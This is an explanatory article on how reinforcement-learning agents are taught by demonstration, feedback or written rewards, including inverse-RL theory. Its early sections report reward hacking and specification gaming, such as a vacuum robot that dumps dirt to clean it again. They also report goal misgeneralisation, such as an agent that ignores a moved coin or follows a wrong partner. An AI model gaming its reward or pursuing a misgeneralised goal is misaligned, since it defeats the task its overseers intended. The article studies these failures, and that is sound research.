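# Teaching reinforcement-learning agents by demonstration, by feedback or by direct specification, and the risk of optimising the wrong signal

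## Tasks, reward signals and the three ways of teaching an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring larger numbers. Engineers have used the method to build strong Go and backgammon programs, make robots walk, and train the language models behind chatbots. In Go the number is easy to supply, with one for a win and minus one for a loss. Most tasks that people want done have no such score, so somebody has to convey the task in another way. They can show the agent what to do, judge its attempts, or write the task down. People have long argued that showing and judging carry a special danger, because they give the agent only evidence about the task.

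### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. A state fully describes the situation, including where the robot is and which rooms are dirty. In each state the robot chooses an action, such as moving or cleaning. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, cleaning might work nine times in ten and jam the brush otherwise. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for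 the future.

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. If following it brings rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value of the policy, J(π), is the average return over all the chance events. Training tries to find a policy with a high value.

Suppose the robot starts in the bedroom, the attic is already clean, nothing jams, and cleaning a room or moving between rooms takes one step. The designer gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the bedroom and 2 for cleaning the kitchen, and sets γ to 0.9. If the robot cleans the bedroom, moves, and cleans the kitchen, it receives rewards of 1, 0 and 2, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. If it goes to the kitchen first and then returns to clean the bedroom, it receives 0, 2, 0 and 1, for a return of about 2.53. The robot therefore does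 better to start with the bedroom. If the designer raises the kitchen's reward to 5, the returns become 5.05 and about 5.23, so the robot does better to start with the kitchen. The designer sets the order only indirectly, through these numbers, so choosing them carelessly can produce an order the designer didn't intend.

### The task and the teaching signal

The task, or true objective, is what the people in charge want done, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the robot, it might be to clean the house by six o'clock without hurting the cat or throwing away anyone's letters. The teaching signal is whatever information the agent receives about the task.

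To teach by demonstration, a family member steers the robot through the house by remote control while it records the states and actions. The robot can then copy the actions. It can also infer a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and optimise that function.

With human feedback, the robot tries to clean and a person judges the result. She might press a button for praise or blame, give a score out of ten, or watch recordings of two runs and pick the better one. Few people have the patience to judge every run, so engineers often train a reward model, a function that predicts her judgements and supplies the reward in her place.

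Direct specification means stating the task in a form the machine can use. A programmer might award one point for every room whose floor sensor reads "clean" at six o'clock. She might also type an instruction in English, or write a formula in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must eventually, always or never happen. If a computer can check the result, as it can with code or a sum, she can write a verifier, a program that runs the check and returns the reward.

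Each of these methods leaves gaps. The person with the remote control always starts in the kitchen, which could be because the kitchen matters most or because the charger is there. The person comparing recordings cannot see under the bed. The programmer's sensor measures floors but nothing about cats. The methods also overlap in practice, since a reward model built from feedback does the same job as a hand-written reward function. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats the two alike because either one is often only a proxy for what the designer had in mind.

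### Can a reward express the task at all?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is the claim that whatever people mean by a goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Whether it is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) defined the phrase and proved exactly when the hypothesis holds.

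Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as an ordering of prospects, which are histories (sequences of observations and actions) or gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions on rational choice. The ordering must compare any two prospects, and it must not be circular. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. Any prospect ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues add, is that putting the same extra step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so the preference may shrink or vanish but not reverse. This factor depends only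 on the added step and serves as the discount.

A family that wants the robot to start with the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next violates this last axiom, because the better order today depends on yesterday's order. The designer can fix this by including yesterday's order in what the robot observes. Otherwise, the four older axioms still guarantee some kind of reward, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened.

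So the hypothesis fails for some goals and holds for a large class of others. If a family's wishes satisfy all five axioms, the theorem establishes that a suitable reward function exists, though the family may still have no idea what it is. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but it takes the preference ordering as input, which the family has trouble stating.

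The mathematician Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics, described the practical side of this difficulty decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, and told their users to make sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that prepares for war by playing war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

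Both machines follow a stated objective, so the classic warning applies primarily to direct specification. But Wiener blamed incomplete communication about the purpose, which can also happen when people teach by example or by praise. He thought it dangerous mainly where nobody can intervene in time.

### Wrong signals, ambiguous signals and goal misgeneralisation

Discussions of this subject often confuse three different reasons why an agent can end up doing something nobody wanted. Separating them helps because each needs a different fix.

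The reward signal may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, repeatedly. With a reward of 1 for each cleaning and γ at 0.9, a robot that cleans three patches of dirt in a row and stops earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that alternates for ever between cleaning and dumping earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. Rewarding the robot at every step for a clean floor, instead of for each cleaning, would remove the incentive to dump dirt.

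Reward hacking means scoring high on the training signal through behaviour that fails the task, as the vacuum robot does. Specification gaming means much the same thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student copying another's homework.

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Call the reward used in training the proxy. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

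J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse. In their example each of the three rooms is truly worth 1. If the proxy pays only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, although the second option is worth twice as much. That pair is hackable. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen turns out to be unhackable, as long as a policy is just a fixed choice of rooms. No gain in score can then make the house dirtier overall. The robot may still never clean the kitchen, so "unhackable" is a weaker compliment than it sounds.

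Unhackable proxies are also rare. If the robot may choose any policy, including those that act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This standard is very strict because a single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order makes the proxy hackable, even if training would never go near them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether training will produce a beneficial, harmful or catastrophic policy.

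A signal can also be accurate and still fit several tasks, which is called partial identifiability. The family member who always starts in the kitchen has made no mistake, but the recordings could equally have come from a family that cares most about the kitchen or one that keeps the charger there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show something similar in a simulated navigation problem with two areas of high reward. When the demonstrator took the best route, as an expert would, the robot learned where the highest reward was and little else. The robot formed a better estimate of the reward when the demonstrator passed through both areas in order to teach it. Further recordings of the expert's route would have added little.

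An instruction in English can be both ambiguous and wrong. A written reward function can also be wrong, but it has the advantage of assigning a number to every case, so it cannot be ambiguous in this way.

The remaining failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal even if it receives the correct reward throughout training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on a video game in which it had to collect a coin at the end of each level and earned the reward if and only if it did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level as capably as before. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to argue that specifying a goal perfectly does not prevent misgeneralisation, and adds that an agent can suffer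 from a bad specification and bad generalisation at once.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term only for agents that keep their skills. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles. Although it could observe the penalties, it collected so many that it would have scored better by doing nothing.

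The coin game is partly a case of ambiguity, since the rewards that the agent received in training fit "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. But the rule behind those rewards does separate the two goals, and sometimes the training data do too. Shah and colleagues trained another agent, in episodes of 25 steps, to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. Monsters were almost always present during training. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and collected fewer apples as a result, although apples had earned it rewards and shields never had. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem without any change to the reward, whereas the vacuum robot needs a different reward and the family's recordings need to be supplemented with another kind of evidence.

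### Does writing the task down avoid a risk?

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a written reward as well as from demonstrations or feedback. Demonstrations and judgements come from people with habits, blind spots and limited time, so an agent that optimises them may drift away from the intended task. A written reward spares the agent from having to infer the task, but people can also write the reward badly, as the bottle factory and the vacuum robot show. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for mistakes in both teaching and writing. Goal misgeneralisation is possible in either case, and it occurred in the coin game even though the written objective was correct.

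Proofs can show what no agent could learn from a signal, or what the signal guarantees under stated assumptions. Studies of human teachers can test whether real people satisfy those assumptions. Experiments with games, robots and language models can show that a failure occurs and what makes it more or less likely, though under conditions the experimenters chose. Observations of deployed systems show what happens in use but seldom isolate the cause.

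## Learning from demonstrations: the methods and what is proved about them

People can do many things they could not write a reward function for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from the car in front, the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write a reward function for driving well. A recording of someone's driving contains these trade-offs implicitly.

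### Behavioural cloning and drift

Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a set of ordinary training examples. Each example pairs a state with the action that the expert took there, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a photograph. In the notation of *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), it looks for

π̂ = arg min E[ℓ(s, π, π*)], with s drawn from the states that the expert visits,

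where π* is the expert's policy and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with it. The method needs no reward and no trial and error, and developers also use it to train language models on example answers.

The average covers only the states the expert visited. Suppose the person with the remote control always steers the cleaning robot through the middle of a doorway. The copy drifts a few centimetres to the left, sees a view that no recording contains, chooses a slightly worse action and drifts further. Roboticists call this compounding error.

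In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses by copying an expert imperfectly. Suppose that a task lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, that the expert never acts at random, and that the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the expert's states. The copy then loses at most about εH² in total reward, and never more than H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the H² with a short calculation. The copy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if it never recovers, it loses the reward for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. If ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9. It would be only 0.1 if each mistake lost just the reward for that step. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much.

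The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, engineers run the copy, ask the expert for the correct action in each state the copy reached, add the answers to the data, and train again. How much this helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If one wrong action loses at most μ in reward once the expert takes over, the H² in the guarantee becomes μH. A robot that has drifted towards a door frame can steer back, so μ is small. If it has fallen down the stairs, μ is about as large as all the remaining reward, and DAgger's advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* accordingly proves that DAgger cannot improve on plain cloning in the worst case.

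Researchers disagree about how much of the drift comes from the length of the task. In problems where the agent picks from a list of actions, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that a different training loss can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon H. Many experiments have found DAgger better than cloning, but they typically did not separate the effect of the loss, so DAgger's advantage may have causes other than task length. In the simulated walking tasks of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning did about as well as DAgger on an easy two-legged walker but worse on a humanoid and a dog, and its losses grew strongly with the horizon. Earlier tests in similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly, had found little such growth. This suggests that the growth comes mainly from a learner that cannot match the expert however much data it has.

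For robots whose actions are continuous, such as joint angles, the worst case is far worse. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a cloned policy can satisfy a standard bound on its training error while its error in use grows as 2ᴴ over H steps. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) had already shown that no change to the learning procedure can avoid exponential growth, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Engineers can slow the growth by having the policy commit to a chunk of k actions at a time. If the policy fits the expert well over the whole chunk, the factor falls to about (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ. For 20 steps and chunks of five, the factor is 1,296 instead of roughly a million. A policy that predicts each action from an earlier state achieves the same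 reduction, so the benefit doesn't depend on carrying out several actions without checking the state in between.

### Inferring a reward from perfect behaviour

An agent that copies an expert perfectly still learns only what the expert does in the expert's own surroundings. If those surroundings change, for example because someone moves a wall, the agent needs to know the expert's goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for inferring that goal.

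A corridor of three rooms shows how inferring a reward from demonstrations works and where it fails. Room 1 leads only to room 2. Room 2 leads back to room 1 or on to room 3, which has no exit. The agent must move at every step until it reaches room 3. It receives a reward of 1 on entering room 3 and 1 on every later step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under reward function A, there are no other rewards. Under reward function B, the agent also receives 2 each time it enters room 2. An observer who knows the layout but not the rewards watches an expert who always heads towards room 3.

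Ng and Russell's method starts by asking which rewards would make that behaviour optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate their condition as

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

Here r lists the reward of each state, P* holds the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and Pₐ holds those under the alternative. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹r gives the value of each state to someone who follows the expert from there on. The condition therefore requires that nobody can gain by departing from the expert's choice once and then following the expert again.

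In the corridor only room 2 offers a choice. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the payments on entering each room. Going right from room 2 is worth r₃(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r₃. Going back once and then always right is worth r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 8.1r₃. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when

1.9r₃ ≥ r₁ + 0.9r₂.

Reward A satisfies this easily (1.9 ≥ 0) and reward B narrowly (1.9 ≥ 1.8). A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, as does any reward that is the same in every room. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the zero reward degenerate because it makes every policy optimal, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

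Ng and Russell avoided the degenerate answers with two rules of thumb, preferring rewards under which the expert beats the alternatives by a wide margin and rewards with few non-zero entries. In the version that Zhu and colleagues solve, a weight λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours small and sparse rewards. For the corridor, any λ between 1 and 1.9 yields a reward for room 3 alone, which is reward A up to scale. Above 1.9 the reward is zero everywhere, and below 0.9 the algorithm adds penalties for rooms 1 and 2. If the expert's true reward was B, the algorithm does not find it at any of these settings.

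The rules of thumb can still work well. Zhu and colleagues gave their program the complete optimal policy for a grid of 256 squares, and 94 per cent of the optimal actions under the reward it recovered matched the true ones. But the condition already requires a good match in the original environment, and such a match is little evidence of how well the reward would work in a changed one.

Suppose a bypass opens from room 1 straight to room 3. Taking it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under either reward, while walking through room 2 is worth 9 under A and 2 + 9 = 11 under B. An agent with reward A should now take the bypass, and an agent with reward B should keep walking through room 2. No number of recordings from the old corridor would have let the observer tell the two rewards apart.

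### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent which stays in the same environment can often do without the answer. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. Nobody knows the weights w. The feature expectations of a policy,

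μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

record how much of each feature the policy collects, with later amounts discounted. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations must earn the same, whatever the weights are.

If the features are entries to each room, the expert, who starts in room 1, has discounted totals of 0 for room 1, 1 for room 2 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for room 3. An agent that matches these three totals earns the same as the expert, which is 9 if the reward is A and 11 if it is B.

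The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and searches for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and searches again. When it stops, some policy on the list comes within ε of the expert for every set of weights, though which policy that is may depend on the weights. The designer can inspect the list and choose one, or the agent can pick from the list at random before each run, with odds chosen so that its average feature expectations come close to the expert's.

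Abbeel and Ng prove that this ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features k. With probability at least 1 − δ, they show, it suffices to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

recorded runs. For three features, a discount of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns that can reach 10, and 95 per cent confidence, the formula asks for about 2,900. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount they miss.

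Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may not recover the true reward. They guarantee performance close to the expert's only in the environment of the demonstrations. An agent that still matches the old numbers after the bypass opens will keep walking. This is the right choice under B, but under A the agent earns 9 when it could have earned 10.

### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts slip, and under Ng and Russell's condition a single slip can rule out the true reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for slips by assuming that the expert usually takes good actions and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the formula for such a noisily rational expert:

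π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)].

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum. It equals the value of the best next action plus a bonus for having several good actions available, which is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Some versions multiply Q by a rationality parameter β. The expert acts at random when β is zero and almost never errs when β is very large.

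Economists derived the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but that their preferences undergo small shocks the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models produce identical behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from a recording whether an odd choice was a mistake or reflected a momentary change in preference.

The expert's slips help distinguish reward A from reward B, under which a perfect expert would behave identically. With β at 1, solving the equations for the corridor shows that an expert with reward A goes right from room 2 about 85 per cent of the time, while an expert with reward B does so only about 29 per cent of the time. Under B, going back to collect another 2 is worth 9.9 and going straight on is worth 10, so the mistake loses only 0.1, and the bonus for keeping options open makes going back the more likely choice.

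In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used this kind of evidence to calculate a probability for each reward. Their Bayesian version of IRL starts with a prior probability for each reward and multiplies it by the chance that an expert with that reward would have acted as recorded. An observer who starts undecided between A and B and sees the expert go right once from room 2 should become about 75 per cent confident in A. After five such choices in a row, that confidence should be 99.6 per cent. Unlike a single best guess, these probabilities show how uncertain the learner is, but they are only as good as the prior and the model of the expert's mistakes.

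### The shaping theorem and partial identifiability

Noise separates A from B, but other rewards remain inseparable even with unlimited recordings. The reason is a theorem that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, which *Inverse Optimization* (2021) restates. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short. Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs, since each γΦ(s′) reappears one step later with a minus sign and the same discount. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) survives, and it is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The theorem assumes that the agent plans with the same discount γ that appears in the formula.

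If room 1 has a potential of −2 and the others have 0, the formula adds 2 for moving from room 1 to room 2 and subtracts 1.8 for moving back. The result is reward C. A round trip from room 2 adds −1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Reward B also adds 2 for entering room 2 but subtracts nothing for going back, and it preserves the optimal policy only because 2 is small enough. If B added 3 instead, the agent would do better to keep returning to room 1 so that it could enter room 2 again.

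Under the maximum-entropy model the theorem has a converse. If two bounded rewards produce the same noisy behaviour in an environment with known transitions and a known discount, they differ only by such a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. Kang credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) and to later work in machine learning. The ambiguity remains even with perfect data, so collecting more recordings of the same behaviour cannot resolve it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) illustrates this with a random reward over ten states and five actions. A reward fitted to the expert's complete policy differed clearly from the one that had produced the behaviour.

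How much this matters depends on how the agent will use the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a reward of log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. This reward encodes only the expert's habits. It still gives the right difference in value between any two policies as long as the transitions and the discount stay fixed, but the agent needs the true reward if either changes.

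The bypass is such a change. Suppose the learner has settled on reward C, and entering room 3 through the new door gives the usual reward of 1. Walking is then worth 11 and the bypass 10, so the agent walks, even if the true reward was A. The shaping formula would have added 2 for the bypass as well, because that move also leaves room 1, and A and C would again have led to the same choice. But the recordings contain no bypass, so the learner has no reason to add anything.

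Economists deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance, after which behaviour determines the rewards of all the other actions. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, the fixed action was replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst could supply. The method therefore requires the analyst to specify part of the reward directly instead of inferring all of it from demonstrations.

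### Adversarial imitation

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is slow in large environments because it repeatedly solves for an optimal policy. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced adversarial imitation, which replaces the search for weights with two neural networks trained against each other. It extends Abbeel and Ng's matching of features and aims to match how often the expert takes each action in each state.

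In each round of training, the agent acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's moves from the expert's. The discriminator outputs a probability D that a given move is the expert's. The agent receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward and so learns to make its moves look more like the expert's. If all goes well, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess, with D at one half everywhere. Because the agent practises in the environment, it also learns what to do after a small error, a situation that a cloned policy may never have seen. This requires a great deal of practice, in a simulator or on a real machine.

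Justin Fu and colleagues tried in 2017 to extract a reusable reward from the same contest. They built the discriminator around a score with the form of a shaped reward,

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

in the hope that g would learn the real reward while h absorbed the shaping. Kang works out what the contest can deliver. When it ends perfectly, the score equals log π*(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action frequencies. That is information which anyone could have obtained by counting the expert's actions. For g to be the true reward, up to a constant, four further conditions must hold. The reward must depend on the state alone, the environment must have no randomness, the states must be suitably connected and covered by the data, and the contest must reach its exact end point. If any of them fails, the shaping ambiguity comes back.

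The corridor fails the condition on connections. No room offers a choice between entering room 2 and entering another room, so the expert's behaviour never shows how much room 2 is worth compared with the others. Opening the bypass would create that choice, and watching the expert afterwards would show how much room 2 is worth by comparison.

### Preferences and irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the expert turns preferences into actions, whether perfectly or with a particular kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a rule that maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and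 has to infer both p and R from it.

Their first theorem is that any reward function R is compatible with any observed policy, because some planner produces that policy from R. For instance, the planner could ignore R and always produce that policy. An expert who walks to room 3 may love room 3 and plan well, hate room 3 and always do what is worst for her, or want nothing and walk to the right out of habit.

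A second theorem concerns an agent that uses what it has inferred in another environment with the same states and actions. The agent's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward. In the worst case over rewards between −1 and 1, the regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The argument uses the reward R for which the gap between the best and worst policies is widest. A policy in the upper half of that gap for R is in the lower half for −R, and the observed behaviour cannot exclude either reward.

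Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations will not solve the problem of inferring a person's reward from their behaviour. Turning a sensible planner and reward into a perverse planner with the opposite reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. An explanation in which the person just follows a fixed policy may be simpler than either, because it leaves out the long list of biases that a realistic account of human planning would need. Simplicity depends on the language of description, so they claim only that this generally happens, not that it happens in every case.

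The theorems assume the best possible data, a complete record of what the person would do in every state. Unlike in the shaping result, demonstrations in more environments need not help, because a sufficiently odd planner can fit those too. However, the theorems allow for absurd planners. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed six types of planner, none of them perverse, and inferred restaurant preferences with some success in simulations. Some of the simulated agents knew they might give in to a nearby doughnut shop, and others did not. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute the success to the restricted set of planners. They conclude that the observer must assume something about how people plan or what they want, since behaviour alone cannot supply those assumptions. People evidently make such assumptions, or they could not understand one another.

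### Wrong models of the expert

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2022 that an observer who assumes the wrong planner will almost always infer the wrong reward. With unlimited data, the usual noisy model still leads to the right optimal policies, even if it misdescribes the expert, provided that the expert's most frequent action in each state is optimal. The inferred reward may still be wrong in that case.

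Suppose the expert in the corridor has reward B and never makes a mistake, so she always goes right. An observer who expects noise with β = 1 will reason as before and, after five choices, be 99.6 per cent confident that her reward is A. This does no harm in the old corridor, where the same actions are best under A and B. When the bypass opens, the agent takes it, whereas the expert would have walked. The observer's confidence came from the assumption about noise, and further recordings would only have increased that confidence.

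In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate examine the discount in the same way. If the observer assumes the wrong discount, then in all but trivial environments there is an extra reward that can be added any number of times without changing the predicted behaviour under one discount, but that matters under the other. For example, add to reward A a reward of 100 for entering room 2 and a penalty of 90 for going back to room 1. For an expert with a discount of 0.9, a round trip from room 2 brings −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the addition doesn't affect behaviour. An agent that adopts this reward but plans with a discount of 0.95 gains 5 on each round trip. It will move back and forth between the two rooms for ever, because it values that at about 51 and going to room 3 at only 20.

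According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Joey Hong and colleagues (2023) showed that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the expert can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. These results establish that such errors are possible, but not how often a particular expert and environment produce them. A person who is deliberately teaching departs from the standard models in another way, because she may take a detour to show the learner something. Cooperative IRL is an attempt to account for this.

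### Other environments, cautious choices and better models

Observing the expert in several tasks can reduce ambiguity about their reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person has the same private reward in every task, such as one for courtesy towards other drivers, and that each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking. They prove that two private rewards defined on states lead to the same optimal behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant, which has no practical effect, so observing a sufficiently varied set of tasks removes the ambiguity that matters.

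An agent that can choose the tasks needs few of them. Suppose the agent knows only that the payment for entering room 2 is between 0 and 3, and the true value is 2. The agent offers an extra 0.5 for taking the bypass, which is then worth 10.5. The expert walks instead, which is worth 11, so the payment must be more than 1.5. Next the agent offers an extra 1.25. The expert takes the bypass, now worth 11.25, so the payment must be less than 2.25. Each demonstration halves the range, which is about 0.003 wide after ten. Amin and colleagues show how to run such a search on every state at once, reaching an accuracy of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations.

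People seldom let a robot redesign its environment and change the rewards in it. When tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, the agent cannot be sure of ever identifying the reward, but it can limit how often it makes mistakes. If the person demonstrates the task whenever the agent's plan falls short of optimal by more than ε, the number of corrections is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward. This result addresses the shaping problem but not Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the proof assumes that the person acts optimally in every task and notices every shortfall larger than ε.

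Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that when no further demonstrations are available, most methods arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as true. They propose keeping all of these rewards and choosing the policy whose worst loss across them is smallest. When the bypass opens and A and B are the only candidates, walking loses 1 if A is the true reward, and taking the bypass loses 1 if B is. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them loses 0.5 on average in either case, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

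Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. A large value is a warning to collect more evidence before letting the agent act. Computing the loss is not always feasible, and their efficient algorithm solves only the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. The guarantee also holds only if the set contains the true reward, which a wrong model of the expert can exclude.

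Schwarzer and colleagues try to learn how people behave instead of assuming it. They collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The behaviour can be clumsy or biased, or even just a gesture, because the method relies only on a statistical connection between behaviour and reward. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. The method came close to the best achievable performance on an earlier benchmark of flawed demonstrations. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations permitted.

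This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour lacks. Somebody has to provide those rewards, which is easy for moving a block to a target and hard for driving well. The people whose goals the system later infers must also behave like the people in the training data. If they are more tired, more skilled or from another culture, the proof no longer applies.

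Experts may also be learning while the agent watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a recommender system that tries to infer a viewer's taste in films while she is still discovering it herself. In one of the two kinds of improvement they compare, her average shortfall per choice, relative to always choosing the best film, shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn what is best for her by predicting her previous choice each time. It cannot in general learn how much she likes the other films, because once she settles on her favourite, her choices reveal nothing more about the rest. For any method of estimating those values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

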